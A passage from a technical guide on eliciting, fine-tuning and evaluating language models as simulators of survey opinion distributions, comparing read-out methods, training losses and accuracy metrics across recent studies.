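*Temperature scaling* can soften overconfident token probabilities. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a T above 1 flattens the distribution without changing the order of the options. This brought GPT-4 down to 0.27 but barely helped Llama 3 70B. But the team chose T by comparing the output with the real answers, which a user without them can't do.

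A table that a model states is still only an estimate. On the US questions and the books, the crowd workers' guesses were 0.25 away from the real answers, and the best model's were 0.20 away. Meister's team don't find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing what the other party thinks, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for the cause of the gap. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and in 200 separate calls it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction had an effect. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages.

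The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant makes this worse. In three families of small open models, the average distance from the requested distribution was about 0.2 before that training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't fix this, because with some prompts a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting is 2.

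This undermines the method in *Out of One, Many*, which averages the model's answers over a realistic mix of personas. Suppose every kind of person in a group splits 60 to 40 in favour of a policy. If the model gives each persona its most likely answer, the whole simulated group is in favour. Adding personas doesn't help, because their errors all run in the same direction. The errors cancel only if some kinds of people lean against the policy.

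Jang and colleagues found much the same thing on 100 OpinionQA questions. They gave GPT-4o 100 personas, each with six traits, and the pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real ones. When they instead asked for the population's percentages in one call per question, without personas, the answers were 0.22 away. In a smaller set of repeated calls, 57% of the persona-question pairs got the same answer all 50 times.

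Answers from newer models vary no more between runs than those from older ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave the same survey 20 times to the same 30 simulated respondents with each of 31 recent models. The median model scored 0.87 on a reliability scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for real people who take a survey twice. This consistency makes a study easy to reproduce, but it also means rerunning a persona adds little variety.

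Some uses, such as asking follow-up questions, need a separate answer from each simulated respondent. For these, Jang's team shuffled the answer options and reworded the question on every call, which cut the distance by 21%. The extra variety comes from the model's sensitivity to order and wording, so it may not resemble the variety among real people. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train models to sample from the distribution given in the prompt. If the user only needs the answers, it is simpler to ask the model for a table and draw respondents from it with an ordinary random number generator.

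### One question about the group, or twenty simulated members

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) made a larger comparison in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 question-group pairs.

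For each pair, they prompted GPT-4o-mini in two ways. In the first, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a randomly chosen member of the group and justify its answer in a sentence. In the second, they asked once for the whole group's distribution. The single query came closer to the real distribution in 77.3% of the pairs, and its Wasserstein distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.107 lower on average. It also came closer to the group's average position in 72.7% of the pairs, so its advantage was not only in matching the spread of answers.

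In many sets of 20 simulated members, all 20 gave the same answer. This helped when the real group was nearly unanimous. If 97% of a group supports something, 20 answers in support are only three points off, while a stated table may well give the opposition too large a share. In general, the stated tables were slightly too spread out, and the simulated members' answers were far too uniform.

Gong and colleagues also found that they could partly predict the errors of the stated tables. A regression that used only the question's text, the group's traits and the prompt format explained about half of the variation in error on questions it had not been fitted to. A pollster with survey results on some questions could therefore estimate where a stated table is likely to be inaccurate on others. The errors tended to be larger for conservative groups. The same regression approach failed completely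 for the simulated members.

The absolute accuracy is harder to judge. The average distance of 0.09 corresponds to a similarity of 0.91, but the team don't report how a uniform guess would score. They tested only one small model, and the survey data was published before the model's training cutoff. These problems affect the comparison between the two prompts less, since both used the same model and survey.

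### When the stated table and the chosen answer disagree

A stated table may estimate opinion well but predict the model's own answers poorly. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated tables with token probabilities for three open models on the World Values Survey. With persona prompts, the two methods gave different top answers on 37% of the questions.

The stated tables had clearly better alignment scores than the token probabilities, 0.84 to 0.88 compared with 0.77 to 0.80. The two methods' top answers were about equally close to the real top answers, so most of the gain came from the shape of the distribution. On a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split), real opinion averaged 0.77. Without a persona, the stated tables were flatter than real opinion, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

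Flat tables can score well simply because a group's own answers are evenly spread. When the prompt named no country, one model's stated tables fitted Mongolia second best of 66 countries and regions, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' survey answers were unusually evenly spread, so a uniform guess would have scored 0.86 for Mongolia, compared with 0.80 for the United States.

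Liu and colleagues propose blending the two read-outs:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

The weight w is fitted to keep D close to the stated table, with a penalty whenever D's top answer differs from the one the model would actually give. Suppose the stated table is (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10) and the token probabilities are (0.21, 0.65, 0.10, 0.04). The first option is highest in the table, but the model would answer with the second. A weight of 0.2 on the token probabilities makes D about (0.36, 0.41, 0.14, 0.09), which puts the second option on top and stays close to the table.

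Across six models and three surveys, the blend raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the distance from real opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. That is an increase of about a sixth, though Liu's team call it slight. The stated table is therefore better for estimating what people think, while the blend is useful for predicting how a model will behave when it plays a member of the group, for example in a simulated town meeting.

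The blend's spread almost exactly matched that of real opinion, even though its distance from real opinion was larger. A simulation can show the right amount of disagreement and still put too many answers on some options and too few on others.

### Real answers in the prompt

In Meister's benchmark, few-shot prompts worked better than persona prompts for the crowd workers and for every model except GPT-3.5. The few-shot prompts also named the group, so the comparison shows that adding answers to a group label helps, but it doesn't show whether answers could replace the label.

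With a persona prompt, the five models predicted on average that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a given book, while the real figure was 33%. They predicted that 25% would be "very likely" to read it, about twice the real 12%. The models had apparently picked up a stereotype of Democrats as bookish, and giving them five real answer distributions removed much of the error.

Zhao's team found the opposite in 2023, when few-shot prompts lowered the scores of older models on OpinionQA. The results in *Speak vs. Know* suggest that the model's age is only part of the explanation. Liu's team report their few-shot results as a combined score, but for token probabilities the distance can be calculated by subtraction. Five real answers lowered the distance for all six models on the book data, by 0.05 on average, and for five of the six on the country data. On the US political questions,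 they raised the distance for all six, by 0.04 on average. Labels like "Democrat" already carry a lot of information about politics and much less about taste in books, so the answers had less to add on the political questions, though this doesn't explain why they increased the distance. Meister's comparison of the two prompts used the 30-answer read-out, so the benefit of examples may also depend on how the user reads out the result.

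In an earlier study, *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, Simmons and Savinov (2024) tested which groups benefit from survey data in the prompt. They used GPT-3.5 to predict how warmly 220 narrowly defined groups of Americans felt towards parties, religions and races on a scale from 0 to 100. In one experiment, the prompt contained some of the group's own average ratings, and the model predicted the rest. In another, it contained complete sets of ratings from other groups. More data reduced the average error in both experiments.

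The benefit differed by race, however. As the prompt included more known ratings, the error kept falling for white respondents, but for Black respondents it stayed flat and then rose. When the examples came from other groups, predictions again improved more for white respondents. Simmons and Savinov suggest this second gap arose because they chose the examples at random from data in which about three quarters of respondents were white, so a white target group was more likely to get examples that resembled it. Choosing examples from similar groups might help, but they did not test this. They also scored only average ratings, so the study doesn't show whether examples improve the predicted spread of answers.

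Both studies put the answers of whole groups into the prompt. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, use individuals' answers instead. Their simulator is a set of agents, each of which is the same language model with a few real answers in its prompt and no demographic traits. In the most practical version, they build one candidate agent from each person in a sample and then choose a small set of agents L that minimises

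$$g(L) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \min_{l \in L} \mathrm{dist}(h,l)$$

where H is the set of people and dist compares a person's answers with an agent's. In words, everyone should have at least one agent that answers much as they do. The algorithm first picks the agent that lowers g the most, then the one that lowers it most given the first, and so on.

The team tested this on 500 Pew respondents and 77 political questions, using 40 questions to build the agents and 37 to test them. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the selected sets of agents matched the respondents more closely than random sets did, and random sets did better than repeated runs of a single agent. With three answers per prompt, selecting an agent took about three minutes when each person's answers were picked at random, and more than three hours when the algorithm also searched for the answers that best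 reproduced that person's views.

Because g depends only on each person's nearest agent, it measures whether the set covers the range of views, not how common each view is. If 90% of people are in one of two camps, a set with one agent from each camp can have a low g, but counting the agents' answers would give a 50/50 split. To get an opinion distribution, a user would have to weight each agent by the number of people nearest to it. Nguyen and colleagues do not test how accurate that would be.

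### Turning free text into ratings

Market researchers often want reasons as well as percentages, and language models are better at writing reasons than at picking numbers on a scale. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses this strength to make simulated answers less uniform. Its authors all work for PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, or Colgate-Palmolive, which sells toothpaste and soap. Both companies stand to gain if simulated consumers can replace some human panels.

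The data are 57 surveys of new personal care products with 9,300 American participants, who rated how likely they were to buy a product on a scale from 1 to 5. The simulation gives the model a persona with traits such as age and income, shows it the product and asks for a short written reply. An embedding model then measures how similar the reply is to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. Apart from a small optional constant, the probability of rating r is

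$$p_r = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_k (\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}$$

where γ_r is the similarity to statement r and γ_min is the lowest of the five. If the similarities are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, and the reply counts as 10% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. The subtraction matters because even opposite statements about buying a product have similar embeddings. The team average the results over six sets of reference statements and then over all the personas.

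Similarity between the real and simulated distributions is measured as 1 minus the largest gap between their running totals. When GPT-4o gave a number directly, it mostly chose 3, and the similarity was 0.26. Written replies raised it to 0.88. With written replies, the correlation between real and simulated average product ratings was 90% of the correlation between two halves of the same human sample. Direct numbers had already reached 80%, so the ranking of products improved much less than the shape of the distribution.

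Without personas, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the real distributions better, scoring 0.91 compared with 0.80 with personas, but its ranking score fell from 92% to 50%. Its ratings had become positive for every product. Real consumers also liked nearly everything, with average ratings close to 4 for all the products, so one fixed distribution for every product would probably match the real distributions well too. The ranking score is therefore better evidence that the simulation captures something about each product.

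Maier and colleagues say they tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the figures may not hold for other surveys. One test used newly written statements to measure how relevant people found the product, and still gave a shape similarity of 0.81 and a ranking score of 82%, but it used the same products and participants. No test compared the ratings with actual sales.

### Choosing a read-out and a prompt

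*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of ways to get survey answers from a language model, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open models to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Asking the model to state percentages gave the most accurate group distributions. Making it choose one of the valid options worked best for predicting individuals' answers. Having it reason in writing before answering did not consistently improve results and used far more computation.

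Ahnert and colleagues asked a language model for answer percentages for each persona, then averaged them across personas. This fixes a flaw in the method from *Out of One, Many*, because a persona's answers can now split 60 to 40 instead of always going to the majority answer. The approach suits a user who knows the make-up of a population but not its opinions.

The best way to get a group's answers from a model also depends on how the model was trained. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better with repeated sampling. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones. Both methods have trouble with long lists of options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked for travel preferences over 300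 airports, and repeated single choices returned the same few. A stated distribution did better but still included only 34 or 35 airports, so it can't be used to estimate preferences for the rarely chosen ones.

| What the user has or needs | Read-out to try first |
|---|---|
| Shares for a named group, from an ordinary chat model | one stated table |
| Shares for a population whose make-up is known | a stated table for each persona, then a weighted average |
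| A prediction for one particular person | a single choice among the valid options |
| A model trained on human behaviour | repeated sampling |
| Ratings with reasons | free text mapped to the scale |

The table omits token probabilities because they are a poor default for chat models. They may still work for a raw text predictor such as the original GPT-3, or after temperature scaling with some real answers. QSTN (2025), a software framework for putting questionnaires to language models, offers most of these read-outs, so a user can try several on the same questions.

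A persona is the only option for a group with no known answers. Including known answers as few-shot context is most likely to help when the group's label gives the model little information about the topic or leads it to stereotype, and when those answers come from closely related questions. On partisan questions about well-known groups, they may not improve predictions and may make them worse. A user with as few as five or six known answers can check by hiding each in turn, predicting it with and without the others in the prompt, and keeping the prompt whose predictions are closer to the real answers.

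## Fine-tuning language models on survey data

Prompting leaves a language model's weights unchanged, so the user has to work around its overconfidence and stereotypes. Fine-tuning on survey data can correct both while preserving the model's knowledge of the world. It adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are close to the published results.

### The loss over answer options

In the standard design, the input is a text that describes a group and then asks a question. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, write the description as a survey question that already has an answer. To simulate Southerners, the prompt asks which part of the United States the respondent lives in, gives "South" as the answer, and then asks the question of interest. The model's probabilities for the answer letters are its predicted opinion distribution,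 and the survey supplies the target. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the prediction from the target, averaged over groups and questions:

$$\text{loss} = \underset{g,\,q}{\text{average}}\;\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{\hat p_k}$$

where p_k is the real share of option k and p̂_k is the predicted one. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's score for option k is simply p̂_k − p_k. If the real shares are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the model predicts (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the loss is 0.105, and the next training step lowers the first score and raises the other two, in proportion to the gaps of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The loss ignores the order of the options. Suh's team also tried training on the Wasserstein distance, but it brought the predictions no closer to the real answers even on that measure.

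Other builders train on single answers. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), each training example contains one respondent's profile, one question and the answer that person gave. The loss is then −ln p̂ for the chosen option. Averaged over everyone in a group, it comes to

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln \hat p_k = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P) + H(P)$$

Both losses are lowest at the same prediction because H(P), the entropy of the real distribution, does not depend on the model. Training on shares is less noisy and takes less computation, because one example with shares carries as much information about the group as hundreds of single answers. But with single answers, the profile can include everything the survey recorded about a person, whereas reliable shares exist only for groups with enough respondents.

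Suh's team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in three ways. Training on the share of each group that chose each answer gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.106 on new questions, and training on 100 single answers per question, in proportion to those shares, gave 0.107. Training only on each group's most popular answer gave 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 the model scored without fine-tuning.

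In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether training on single answers preserves the spread of opinion by measuring how often two answers to the same prompt match. Before training, the median rate for three of four small models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After training on enough data, all four came close to the human rate on three surveys, but a model trained on little data can end up either too uniform or too varied.

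Ziaei (2026) reports the opposite in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*. Models fine-tuned on 15 World Values Survey questions became more accurate but less varied. The most accurate model's answers had only half the standard deviation of human answers, and only 11% for Nigeria. Much of the conflict probably comes from the methods. That model was trained by direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, not to match the share of people who gave each answer. Ordinary fine-tuning of a smaller model reduced the spread only from 73% of the human level to 68%. Ziaei's main tests also used only the model's most likely answer for each persona, which removes variety. Sampling at a higher temperature barely helped the preference-trained models, but Ziaei did not try it on the model that had ordinary fine-tuning.

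### Training on Pew's polls, group by group

Suh and colleagues built a training set called SubPOP from 3,229 questions in Pew's American Trends Panel. It contains about 70,000 answer distributions, covering the same 22 US groups that Zhao's team used. They tested the trained models on OpinionQA, whose 14 polls they had kept out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey by a different organisation. Both tests used new questions, but most of the groups were also in the training data.

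| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, group label in the prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across four models, fine-tuning cut the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the real ones on OpinionQA by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 46%, which is more than the paper's averages support. The best model was still about three times as far from the real answers as a resample of the respondents.

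The team also tested groups that were missing from the training data, such as age bands. For Americans aged 18 to 29, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B lowered the distance from 0.185 to 0.096. On average, fine-tuning closed 43% of the gap between prompting and resampling for new groups, nearly as much as the 47% for groups in the training data. The figure was lower for Orthodox Christians (30%) and for people who gave their race as "other" (28%).

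These gains could have come from better predictions about Americans in general rather than about specific groups. To check, Suh's team compared each group's real answers with predictions for other groups. The fine-tuned model's error was larger when the two groups differed more, for example in education, as expected if the model uses the group label. The model without fine-tuning showed no such pattern.

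The study is less informative about future opinion, because 12 of the 14 OpinionQA polls predate every poll in the training set. The prompting baseline is also weak. Suh's team used raw text predictors, and adding five of the group's real answer distributions to the prompt made the OpinionQA predictions worse. Prompting a chat model to write a table of percentages, the best method in Meister's benchmark, would have been a stronger baseline.

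More data helped, with diminishing returns. Fine-tuning on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from using the full dataset. The team extrapolated that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the resampling distance.

### Learning how answers shift between backgrounds

A model that fits its training shares perfectly also reproduces their sampling error, so a user could publish the training shares instead. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) try to make a model's predictions more accurate than the shares it trains on. They define each group by answers to five or six background questions on subjects such as age, sex and politics. Many groups contain only a handful of respondents, so their observed shares are very noisy.

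Training has two stages. The first fits the model to the observed shares, much as Suh's team do. The second uses pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as living in a town or the country. It ranks the answers in each group from highest to lowest and measures how far the answer at each rank moves between the groups, a technique called quantile mapping. It estimates this shift from all pairs with the same difference, applies it to the prediction for one group, and trains the model to give the result for the other. Only the smaller group's prediction is corrected, because the larger group's data are more reliable.

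The underlying assumption is that each trait has its own separate effect. If x is the trait that changes from x₀ to x₁, and d₁ and d₂ are two settings of all the other traits, then

$$P(C \mid x_1, d_2) \;\propto\; P(C \mid x_0, d_2)\,\frac{P(C \mid x_1, d_1)}{P(C \mid x_0, d_1)}$$

where C is the chosen answer. In words, if a certain answer is 1.5 times as common among young villagers as among young townspeople, the same factor applies to the old, before rescaling to a total of one. The rule fails if, say, more education moves the left and the right in opposite directions. The proof is also for this ratio and not for the quantile mapping used in training, so it is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.

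In the main test, the model predicted full survey results for questions, groups and surveys that had all appeared in training. The team took 20 questions from each of five surveys covering Europe, China and the wider world, and trained on 1,000 to 4,000 respondents. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.135 for the raw training shares, 0.121 after fine-tuning on shares alone and 0.106 with both stages. The team estimates that its method needs 53% to 69% fewer real respondents for the same accuracy. The advantage became marginal with large training samples.

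The saving may be smaller in practice, because raw shares are an easy baseline to beat for tiny groups. A survey statistician would smooth the shares with a regression that borrows information from similar groups, and Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with such a regression.

They also trained on 46 countries in the World Values Survey to test whether the learned shifts carry over to new questions and countries. The second stage reduced Qwen3-4B's distance from 0.073 to 0.058 on new questions, from 0.076 to 0.067 in eight African countries missing from the training data, and from 0.077 to 0.071 when both the questions and the countries were new. The gain was smaller in new countries, presumably because shifts such as the one between young and old differ between countries.

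### Predicting a departure from the national result

Polls often report a reliable national figure but have too few respondents to break it down by group. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gives a language model the national result and trains it to predict how each group differs from that result. If the learned adjustment is zero, the prediction is the national result.

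Suppose 50% of a country supports a new road charge, 30% is neutral and 20% opposes it, and the user wants the split among rural people over 60. Imam does not disclose how the adjustment enters the model, but one simple way is to multiply each national share by a learned factor and rescale:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_{0,k}\, m_k}{\sum_j p_{0,j}\, m_j}$$

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
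| National share | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Learned factor | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Predicted group share | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.97, so the last step is to divide each by 0.97. If a survey of the group then found 0.38, 0.29 and 0.33, the total variation distance would be 0.02 for the prediction and 0.13 for the unadjusted national result. The model doesn't have to predict how popular the charge is, only that older rural people like it less than others do. But the user must already have a national result for the same question, or some other good estimate to start from.

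Imam trained on more than 12 million published group distributions, covering over 10,000 questions in about 40 European countries. The paper does not name the surveys or the base model, which it describes only as an open model with a few tens of billions of parameters. It also withholds the training procedure, the data and the finished weights. Imam's company sells a simulation platform that uses the model, and nobody outside it can reproduce the results. The tests are unusually informative all the same, because they include strong baselines and some failures. These are average total variation distances:

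| Test set | National result | Statistical model | Imam's model | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 278 new questions | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.045 | – |
| Random sample of predictions on new questions | – | – | 0.047 | 0.033 to 0.037 |
| Surveys carried out after the base model's release | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.037 to 0.039 |
| Study of attitudes to migration | 0.042 | – | 0.051 | – |

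On the 278 new questions, Imam's model had 12% less error than the statistical model, which adds the group's typical gap on earlier questions to the national result. The questions were new in wording, but nearly all came from survey series in the training data, and the countries were familiar. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models, given the same national result and a few examples but no special training, were clearly more accurate on new questions. On a set of familiar opinion surveys, the two approaches tied.

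Most questions in the newest surveys repeat earlier ones. Taking the new national figure and adding the group's last known difference from the national figure gave an error of 0.041 there, lower than that of Imam's model, without using a language model.

The adjustments did not transfer to unfamiliar surveys. On the migration study and three other sources outside the main training series, the model had a larger error than the unadjusted national result, though the difference on a set of travel surveys was within the margin of error. Imam proposes an "evidence gate", which uses known answers from a survey to decide when to apply the adjustment. In a test with an earlier version of the model, the gate kept the gains on opinion surveys and almost always returned the national figure on a transit operator's survey, where the adjustments made the estimates worse. Setting the gate requires real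 group results from each new survey, so a user who has none can't use it.

### Reinforcement learning with a distributional reward

A model that simulates individual respondents should match each person's answer and also match the share of the group that gives each answer, but these goals can conflict. Rewarding the model only for individual matches pushes it toward the most common answer, because that guess is the most likely to be right. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for matching the group's shares. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons in writing, gives an answer and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

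For options without an order, the added reward for answer a is

$$R_{\text{dist}}(a) = p_g(a) - \bar f_g(a)$$

where p_g(a) is the real share of group g that chose a, and f̄_g(a) is a running average of how often simulated members of the group have chosen it lately. If 30% of real Republicans picked an answer and 50% of the simulated ones have been picking it, giving it again costs 0.2 points. An answer that the simulation gives too rarely earns a bonus. For ordered options, the reward uses the gaps between running totals, as the Wasserstein distance does. The full reward also includes one point for matching the real respondent and a small bonus for the right format.

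The team trained Qwen3-4B on 174 questions from two waves of Pew's panel and held out a third wave with 65 questions. The questions and the wave were new at test time, but the kinds of group were not, and some panelists may have taken part in all three waves. The results for the held-out wave are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model and the national shares:

| Method | Individual answers right | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Correlation of group differences |
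|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy and distributional reward | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on shares | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Real overall shares for everyone | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The last column measures whether each group departs from the overall result in the right direction. The distributional reward reduced the divergence by 15% with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning on shares reduced it much further, but the simulated groups hardly differed from one another in the way real groups do. This can happen because giving every group the real overall shares, as in the bottom row, produces the lowest divergence of all.

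This is a useful warning about the metric, but the comparison doesn't test Suh's design fairly. Each of Suh's prompts names one trait, and the target is the share of that group giving each answer. Ma and colleagues put up to 12 traits in the prompt but took the target from one randomly chosen group. A prompt describing a Republican woman from the South would sometimes get the target for Republicans and sometimes the one for women. The model can at best average these targets, which dilutes the effect of each trait and probably makes it hard to detect among sampled answers.

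Training with a distributional reward does not guarantee realistically varied answers either. When Ziaei used a different distributional reward on a 9-billion-parameter model, the spread of its answers fell from 73% of the human level to 21%.

### Simulating whole respondents

All of these designs treat questions separately. Suppose half of a population is satisfied with life, half is happy, and the two groups are mostly the same people. A simulator can get both shares right and still produce as many satisfied but unhappy people as satisfied and happy ones. It then has *marginal fidelity*, a match on the answer shares for each question alone, but lacks *structural fidelity*, a match on how the answers relate to one another.

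The team behind Distribution Shift Alignment takes on this problem in a second paper. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tune two copies of a language model:

1. The first learns from single answers and predicts the shares for each question.
2. The second learns from complete questionnaires. It answers one question at a time in random order, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and produces 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated person.
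3. A final step gives the candidates weights so that the weighted shares match the first model's predictions as closely as possible, and then draws whole questionnaires by weight.

The last step never edits an individual answer, so each simulated person remains consistent. It reaches the required shares while changing the second model's mix of candidates as little as possible.

The team tested this on a 21-question scale of human values from the European Social Survey and a 12-question survey of teachers' confidence in their own abilities. The tests used a new question theme, a new country, or both. In the hardest test on the European data, where both were new, the method matched the single-question shares as well as ordinary fine-tuning did. Its error on combinations of answers was lower, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.045 compared with 0.061. It also reduced the average error in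 Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions, from 0.378 to 0.078. A simpler model that answered in a fixed order and had no final correction did nearly as well on consistency, with an error of 0.099, but worse on the single-question shares.

Trained on only 1,000 respondents, the method still captured much of the structure. Its divergence on combinations of answers was 0.022, half that of ordinary fine-tuning on the same people, though its single-question shares were less accurate than with the full data. In the full-data test with new themes in familiar countries, its divergence was 0.021, far above the difference of less than 0.001 between two resamples of real respondents.

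### When fine-tuning is worth the cost

A small team can manage the computing that fine-tuning requires. Suh and colleagues' method and the whole-respondent method train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Distribution Shift Alignment updates only the model's last layers, on four consumer graphics cards. The larger task is assembling thousands of survey questions with consistent groups and checking that none of the test questions is in the training data.

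For a one-off question about a named group, a strong general-purpose model is the better first choice, and in Imam's tests it was also more accurate on new questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, similarly found that a model without fine-tuning was as accurate as fine-tuned ones on most quantities, including which questions would get higher average answers. However, fine-tuning helped predict which questions people would disagree about most.

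Fine-tuning makes more sense for an organisation that runs the same survey year after year, has past results to train on and needs breakdowns for many groups. It also suits users who can't send data to an outside provider. A compressed version of Imam's model runs on a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The whole-respondent method is the only one of these designs that trains the model to reproduce the links between answers, which matters for producing complete, consistent questionnaires.

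A small preference model such as GPO takes less compute to train and suits a user who already has some of the group's answers. A fine-tuned language model needs only a description of the group, and can predict its answers to a question that no pollster has asked. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how closely the new question resembles the ones in the model's training surveys.

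## Testing a simulator against a real survey

Prompted models, fine-tuned models and small preference models all produce the same kind of output, so the same procedure can test any of them. The tester fixes the target population, holds out questions and groups, chooses a distance between simulated and real answers, measures how closely two human samples agree, and adds simple predictions as baselines. The tester should do this before looking at any scores, because it is usually possible to find some distance or subset of questions that makes a favourite simulator look good.

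### Population, weights and held-out data

The real and simulated shares must describe the same population. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* modelled simulated respondents on people who took a Baltimore survey in 2025 and compared them with a new sample from 2026. Each sample had its own weights, which adjusted it to the same adult population. If a tester weights only the human answers, some of the measured error will come from the make-up of the simulated sample rather than the model.

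The tester should hold out questions, groups or both, depending on what the simulator is for. Rewordings of the same question should stay on the same side of the split, and so should overlapping groups. The test also needs questions that the groups answer differently, which is why *SimBench* (2025) draws its group-level tests from questions with significant variation between groups.

If the simulator receives some of the group's real answers, its predictions should be scored against answers from different people in the group. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) divides respondents at random for most of its tests, using one half for the starting shares and the other half for the answers to predict. Without such a split, the same chance errors can appear in both the input and the target, and reproducing them would improve the simulator's score.

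### What one distance hides

Take the ten respondents from the first example again and compare two simulations of their answers on the four-point scale:

| | Shares | Wasserstein distance | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10) | – | – | – | 0.65 |
| Too uniform | (0, 0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Too divided | (0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.05 |

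Two of the three distances are the same for both simulations, even though the first removed the extremes and the second doubled them. The Jensen-Shannon distance is smaller for the second, divided group, which leaves no option empty, but it doesn't show the direction of the error either. The ratio of simulated variance to real variance does show the direction, at 0.38 for the first simulation and 1.62 for the second, so a tester should report it next to whichever distance they choose.

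A small distance can also hide the wrong winner. Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *RADIUS*, a test suite from Amazon, give an example from a question about limiting sugar. About 57% of real respondents chose the first of two answers, but only 34% of the simulated ones did. The total variation distance is 0.23, hardly worse than the simulations in the table, and the majority is on the wrong side. RADIUS therefore reports four measures for each question:

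- *Top rank match* is 1 if the simulator's most popular option is also the real favourite, or is statistically tied with it.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of all the options.
- *Total variation distance* measures how far apart the shares are.
- *Distribution homogeneity* is 1 if a chi-squared test finds no significant difference between the real and simulated answers.

The measures often rank simulations differently. On questions from the General Social Survey, simulated respondents picked the right top option 67% to 77% of the time. A bell-shaped distribution that ignores the content of the question was right 45% of the time, but its total variation distance was lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.31 to 0.38. Łajewska's team also retrained the fine-tuned simulator from *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. Fine-tuning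 reduced the distance on 82.5% of questions, but on 45.9% of those questions the simulator still picked the wrong top option, which is an important error for someone choosing between two policies or products.

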